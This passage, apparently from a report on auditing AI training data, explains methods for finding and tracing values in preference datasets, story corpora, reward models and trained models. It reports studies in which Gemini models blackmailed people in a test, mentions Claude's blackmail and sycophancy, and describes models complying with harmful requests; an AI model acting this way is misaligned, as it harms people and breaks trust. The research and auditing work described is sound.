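Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some results for five of them. The third column shows how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change, in percentage points | Share of pairs with the feature |
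|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH | Helps with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
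| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

Some preferences conflict across datasets. Raters for HH tended to reject answers that helped with harmful requests, while voters on Chatbot Arena tended to reject refusals. Voters on Reddit and Chatbot Arena tended to favor flippant jokes, but HH raters tended to reject them. Developers often train on several datasets at once, and a reward model trained on conflicting ones may learn a compromise that none of the groups wanted.

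The result on sustainability shows why an auditor should read some of the pairs before interpreting a number. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the answers brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant to the request. It seems unlikely that the raters simply don't care about the environment, since about three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it.

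The researchers also read the Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. To test the effect of correcting these votes, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a standard set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on other skills, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

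This is a large gain from a small correction, but the reward model still got more than half the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. Reversing the labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's. That is easy to defend when the request is dangerous, but harder when voters have marked a model down for refusing a harmless request, so people should read the pairs before reversing any labels.

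The features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH, so they miss most of what the reward model could predict about raters' choices on HH. They also don't show why people chose as they did, though Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn from a correlation even if the feature didn't cause anyone's choice.

If a dataset records who made each choice, an auditor can also see where raters differ. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer could let users choose their own format without also tailoring political content to them.

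### Recovering written principles

A list of features can still be awkward to discuss with people outside the project. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, summarise a dataset as a short list of principles in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to judge answers. Their method works backwards from the judgements to principles that would reproduce them:

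1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that mean much the same.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the program counts how often it picks the answer that people chose.
5. The program discards principles that do more harm than good or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest.

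The researchers test the final list by checking whether a model that follows it makes the same choices as people did. As with OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training, so they also tried the method on data with every choice reversed. With no principles, the model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. With principles recovered from half the reversed data, it agreed with 61% of the reversed choices in the other half. The principles evidently captured some of the pattern in the choices, but far from all of it.

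The method also revealed some preferences that developers may not want. Among the choices to which it applied, a principle favouring numbered lists predicted about 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. One favouring overly long answers predicted about 57% in both.

The main limitation is that several sets of principles can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of answers. In 90 of them, one answer is both longer and more accurate, and raters choose it every time. In the other 10, the longer answer is less accurate, and raters choose it five times. "Choose the longer answer" and "choose the more accurate answer" each predict 95 of the 100 choices. As with the demonstrations about cheese, the auditor needs more cases like the last 10, where the two principles predict different choices.

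This matters most when an auditor describes a group of people. Findeis and colleagues looked at why PRISM participants born in one region rated a particular model highly, and the recovered principles suggested that these participants liked concise answers. The researchers derived this explanation from 30 pairs and tested it on the same pairs. They warn that when several explanations are equally good, someone could pick one that reflects badly on a group.

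Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten findings from each method per dataset. Of their own method's 50 findings, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which also did not detect the Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. They designed both the comparison and one of the methods, but acknowledge that *Inverse Constitutional AI* finds broader principles and that the two methods can complement each other. An auditor could use either method to look for surprises in half the data, then have people label the other half to confirm the important ones.

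### Auditing a body of stories

Stories have no chosen and rejected answers, and what an act means may depend on something that happens 200 pages later. Before reading them for values, an auditor should find out where the stories came from, who wrote them and when, what genres they are, and whether the files are complete.

These basic checks can reveal a lot. Developers used BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published novels from the website Smashwords, to train early language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. Its creators described it in a few sentences and six statistics, and reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the files and found only 7,185 different books. They looked for repeated file names, compared the contents with a standard program and read the five cases in which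 the copies differed. 2,930 books appeared more than once, six of them five times.

Many of the copies exist because the collection sorts books into genre folders, and a book can be in several. Romance makes up 26.1% of the files, fantasy 13.6% and vampire stories 5.4%, but a novel in both the romance and young adult folders counts twice. A model trained on all the files also processes that novel twice, so an auditor should include the copies when measuring what the model is trained on, but remove them before measuring the range of stories.

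Bandy and Vincent also found 98 empty files. The collection's own rule was that every book should have more than 20,000 words, but they found 655 files that were shorter, which suggests that many had lost part of their text. One copy of a novel contained only 30% of it, and another book's copy stopped after 28 words. A novel that breaks off early, like a book cut into short passages, may include a crime but leave out its condemnation.

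A small share of writers may also produce most of a collection's text. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most prolific 10% of authors wrote 59% of the words. Bandy and Vincent used Smashwords figures to estimate how many authors contributed to BookCorpus. Their estimate of about 3,490 should be about 3,200, because they entered the number of books as 7,815 instead of 7,185. The error makes little difference, and it could be found because they published the calculation.

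None of this shows what the characters do. To find out, an auditor can sample whole stories and have at least two people record who does each serious harm and to whom, whether the narrator or another character objects, and what happens to whoever is responsible. For stories about AI, they should also record whether the one doing harm is an AI.

The auditor should report the results separately for each kind of character. Suppose a sample contains 200 harmful acts, of which 120 (60%) lead to punishment. Villains commit 120 of the acts and are punished for 108, while heroes commit 80 and are punished for 12. The overall figure doesn't show that 85% of the heroes' harmful acts go unpunished, and a model cast as a helpful hero might copy that pattern.

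### What an outsider can check

Anyone can audit a public dataset such as HH or PRISM, but outsiders have to rely on documentation when a developer keeps its data private. The fullest kind is a *datasheet*, a set of answers to standard questions about why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Bandy and Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus years after its release, when the collection was no longer public, and they obtained the files only through a security flaw in its creators' website. A *model card* describes a finished model, and even this is often missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

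Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a summary must appear on the company's website and wherever it publicly distributes the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market.

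The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a six-page template that companies have to follow. Companies give general information, then list their data sources under public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A final section covers how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. The law requires breadth more than technical detail, and Slaughter and May notes that companies can say less about data they license.

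Such a summary could reveal that a company trained on its users' conversations or on synthetic text. It is much less useful for an audit of values, because it describes the data's sources but not their contents. An outsider could learn that a company used a set of public votes without learning that the voters disliked refusals. To judge a preference dataset, the outsider would also need the instructions to raters, some information about the raters, a sample of the pairs and the individual labels.

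By 12 January 2026, a search that Blankvoort and colleagues describe as exhaustive had found only five summaries, none from a major developer. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that the AI Accountability Lab based on their work, now lists 80. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The lab calls this second list preliminary, and it may include models whose summaries exist but are hard to find. Citing the news site Euractiv, the lab also says that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

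The lab has graded 64 of the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The best grades went to smaller projects, such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above a C+ on either measure. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

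These grades reflect the lab's own criteria and are not a legal judgement. Outsiders can see whether a summary is clear and complete, but without access to the data they have little way of telling whether it is true. A regulator or an independent auditor with access could draw a random sample from the training data and compare it with the summary.

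## Auditing the trained model and tracing its values to a source

A developer can audit every text in a dataset and still end up with a model that has values nobody put in that dataset, because the model had already learned from other data. Developers usually make a reward model by using raters' comparisons to train a *base model*, a language model that has finished pretraining and can often already follow instructions. What the base model learned earlier can still affect how the reward model scores answers that no rater judged.

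### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. A language model writes with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers paired a question with each token in turn as the answer, recorded the reward model's score and sorted the results. Scoring the whole vocabulary is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, which a sample of answers could miss.

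In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The new study used 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, the researchers scored only words from lists that psychologists had compiled. *Agency* words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", while *communion* words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the questions asked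 for the worst thing. A model that gave some words high scores regardless of the question would not show this reversal.

The two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect size 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking picked at random from the Llama group would favour agency more than one from the Gemma group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models leaned toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

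The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns. When they asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the researchers asked for the worst thing, so those three differences may have little to do with values.

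Size could explain some of these results, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models themselves. Small Gemma and Llama models of similar size showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, even when they had only been through pretraining. To compare two models across all the tokens they share, the researchers gave each token the score

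$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives the token as an answer and *q* is the probability that Llama does. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 30%. The score is 0.175 × 1.79, or about 0.31. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a larger ratio, but its score is almost zero because neither model would ever write it. The researchers compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes in 21 pairings. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every one, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

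### How much preference data reduces the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed early but stopped changing about a third of the way through training, without closing. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data helped. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to counteract the difference between the two base models.

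That number doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the others after about 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

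The researchers trained their reward models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited preference, but they didn't test this. It's also uncertain whether a preference for the word "Freedom" affects how a reward model scores a page of advice about caring for a parent. A developer can check by training reward models from two base models on the same comparisons and testing both on full answers.

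### Testing what a reward model rewards

Word-by-word scoring suits questions with one-word answers. For longer text, an auditor can label the features of each answer and use a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the score. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) call this amount the *feature imprint*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the HH dialogues for two wanted features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence. They then compared two public reward models, only one of which had been trained on HH.

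Before training on HH, the model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with the same other features. After training, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the harmless text's chance of being preferred rose from 30% to 89%. The advantage of eloquent text fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, but eloquent text would still be preferred in 69% of otherwise even comparisons. Training on HH evidently taught the model to reward harmlessness but did not stop it from rewarding eloquence.

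The reward model trained on HH still disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues call this *alignment resistance*, but the model may have been right about some of those pairs. Where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference between the answers, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with them. Either the raters made mistakes on that second group of pairs or the models share a bias, and people would have to read the pairs to find out which.

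The researchers also had a model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning. Agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. Rewriting the text, like padding an answer to test the effect of length, gives better evidence of a cause than a regression does.

To compare reward models with survey answers, Elle turned their scores into percentages using the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to several options. If "yes" scores one point more than "no", the model counts as 73% in favour. If 60% of a group says yes, the difference is 13 percentage points and the match is 0.87 out of 1. Doubling every score would leave the order of the answers unchanged, but the model would count as 88% in favour and the match would fall to 0.72. A poor match may therefore partly reflect how spread out the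 scores are. In Elle's study, the match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven reward models. Adding a description of a group to the prompt didn't reliably move the scores towards that group's opinions, so developers can't rely on such prompts to correct a reward model's lean.

### Whether these tests predict the final model

None of these three studies trained a language model with the reward models it tested. The RLHF formula given earlier implies that a high score for an answer has little effect if the language model almost never gives that answer, or if the developer keeps the model close to its original form. Selecting answers with a reward model can also give a different result from training with it, as happened with Claude 2's sycophancy.

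Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Value Drifts*. They had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked the same side as preferred throughout. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a small Llama model by reinforcement learning. The Llama model's support for immigration changed by no more than two percentage points, whichever side was marked as preferred. They attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the original model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Testing a reward model therefore shows which way training will push, but an auditor has to test the final model to see how far it moved.

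### Tracing a value by retraining

An auditor who has found a value in the final model can look for its source in four main ways. The table lists them from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the source | Whether the source made a difference | At least one training run for each suspected source | Other material teaches the same value, so a real source looks harmless |
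| Compare checkpoints between stages | When the value appeared | A few thousand test answers per checkpoint | A late stage gets the blame for something an earlier one prepared |
| Estimate the influence of single examples | Which examples probably encouraged the value | $30 to $500 to rank 378,341 pairs in one study | Examples that resemble the behaviour rank highly without having caused it |
| Search for matching text | That the wording is in the data | Mostly the time to read the results | It misses other wordings and counts harmless uses |

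Retraining gives the strongest evidence because the developer changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Repeating only post-training is cheaper, but runs can differ by chance.

A negative result is also hard to interpret, as Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the data for OLMo 3. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model blackmailed people in a test and often doubted that the year was 2026. These traits did not persist when the team used the original OLMo answers to the same prompts, so the difference must have come mostly from the answers.

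The team then looked for the examples that caused these behaviours. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to produce blackmail, and using OLMo's answers for only these prompts prevented it, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for the confusion about the year and the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. The remaining Gemini answers may contain milder versions of the behaviour, or may suggest a character who would behave that way.

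An auditor who had only deleted the role-play examples would have wrongly ruled them out as a source of the blackmail. Replacing suspect answers is a better test, because the new answers also show the model what to do instead. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it has learned to role-play readily. This could also contribute to Claude's blackmail, along with the possible sources discussed earlier, but nobody has shown that it does.

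### Comparing checkpoints between stages

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. Bhatia and colleagues adapted 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM and had each checkpoint answer every question five times, for 2,750 answers per checkpoint. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Most of the models' stances formed while they were imitating example answers. When the small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. These shifts matched the datasets, where 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets'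 creators, however, mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on standard preference datasets changes values very little, because the two answers in a pair seldom differ in values. This seems too strong given their own figures. On climate change, two of the three training methods they tried raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than the change they attribute to Alpaca. Preference training can also change values when the answers in a pair clearly differ in them. With pairs written to support or oppose a position, a method that trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points.

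Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash trained only by pretraining and imitation scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. The team warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for later Gemini models.

Comparing checkpoints narrows the search to a training stage but doesn't identify the examples responsible. It can also suggest the wrong stage. A pretrained model may already have a tendency that shows only once it learns to answer questions, and the tendency would then seem to come from the example answers it was trained on. Training a different base model on the same examples helps show whether the tendency came from pretraining or from those answers.

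### Estimating influence and searching the text

*Influence* methods estimate the effect of each training example, because retraining a model once for each of several hundred thousand examples is impractical. Many compare gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's weights. If a training example would change the weights in much the same direction as training on an unwanted behaviour, it probably encouraged that behaviour.

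Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, use a cheaper comparison. They found that OLMo 2 refused harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. To trace this, they recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each preference pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, which gives a direction *d*. They found the direction *b* of the unwanted change in the same way, from answers given before and after preference training. The score of each pair is the cosine of the angle between the two:

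$$\text{score} = \frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the pair pushes the model exactly towards the behaviour, 0 means it is unrelated, and −1 means it pushes the opposite way. Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge each pair.

Xiao and Aranguri then checked the ranking by retraining. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%, and reversing the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%. In some of these pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. More than a third of the behaviour remained after the removal, so either the ranking missed some causes or other pairs produced the behaviour once the top ones were gone. Google DeepMind's team points out that influence methods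 usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. That effect may be close to zero when many different subsets of the data would each produce the trait.

The cost also grows with the amount of data. At the same price per item, ranking a billion pretraining documents with the cheap method would cost about $80,000. Success on a model built for testing may be misleading. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations strong enough for simple tools to identify the subject. Ordinary training on varied data is harder to trace, which makes the OLMo 2 result more useful.

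Searching the data for matching text is the easiest method and works best for unusual words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everyone else's. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, and the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers that mentioned them higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

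The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI thinks that models trained with the reward wrote some of the answers that later models imitated. The matching text was therefore both a cause and partly a result of the habit, and a search alone would not have led to the reward. A search for a value such as respect for independence will miss more, because the value has no word as distinctive as "goblin".

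### Traits that leave no trace in the text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, then trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists, in which no reader could have found the preference. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, in some cases it named the teacher's much more often than before.

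The effect occurs only under certain conditions:

- The teacher and student must be closely related. In its usual form, both start from the same weights.
- The size of the trainable addition matters. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, whose *rank* sets how many independent directions of change it allows. One Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. Afterwards it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.
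- The test has to resemble the training. The 50.4% came from a student with the same standing instruction in both. With no instruction in the test, the figure was 12.9%.
- Some models don't show it. The researchers found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This is convincing for the small open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. Most of the experiments also concern favourite animals, so it is uncertain how easily a moral value would pass this way.

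A developer can reduce the risk by having a model from another family write the data. De la Fuente and Conmy found that this can lower the student's accuracy. It also doesn't stop every transfer that is hard to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights, yet the blackmail behavior still passed from one to the other after the team removed the most suspicious examples.

### A worked audit

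Suppose an assistant that gives personal advice seems to favour independence over family ties. When people ask whether to take a job far from an ageing parent, it usually tells them to go. An auditor could trace this tendency in six steps. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. Confirm the lean. The auditor writes 200 dilemmas with good arguments on both sides, and the assistant recommends independence in 70% of them, with a margin of error of about six points. If its advice changed with whatever the user seemed to want, the problem would be sycophancy. If it changed with the wording, there would be no stable value to trace. The auditor also asks people from the groups the assistant serves, because if 70% of them gave the same advice, the lean might not be a distortion.

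2. Test the saved checkpoints. The figure is 52% after pretraining, 68% after imitation and 70% after preference training. Most of the lean therefore appeared during imitation, and the last two points could be chance. A figure near 70% after pretraining would have pointed to the base model, and a jump at the end to the reward model or the comparisons.

3. Test the reward model with pairs of answers that match in length and tone. If it has no preference, it probably isn't maintaining the lean. If it favours independence, the auditor trains another from a different base model on the same comparisons. A lean that disappears came from the first base model, while one that remains suggests the comparisons, unless both base models share it.

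4. Search the example answers and rank them by influence. Of 10,000 answers, 500 concern family decisions, and 400 of those recommend independence. This makes the 400 answers suspects, but doesn't show that they caused the lean.

5. Repeat the imitation stage in three versions, several times each. Replacing the 400 answers with balanced ones lowers the figure from 68% to 54%. Dropping them gives 67%, and replacing 400 unrelated answers gives 69%. The 400 answers matter, but the rest of the data produces the same lean without them, so the developer should replace them instead of deleting them. If all three versions had stayed near 68%, the auditor would have had to look elsewhere.

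6. If the example answers had looked balanced in the fourth step, find out which model wrote them. The auditor has a model from another family answer the same prompts and trains on the new answers. If the lean disappears, it came from the first writing model, even if no reader can point to it in the text. If it remains, the prompts or the base model are more likely sources.
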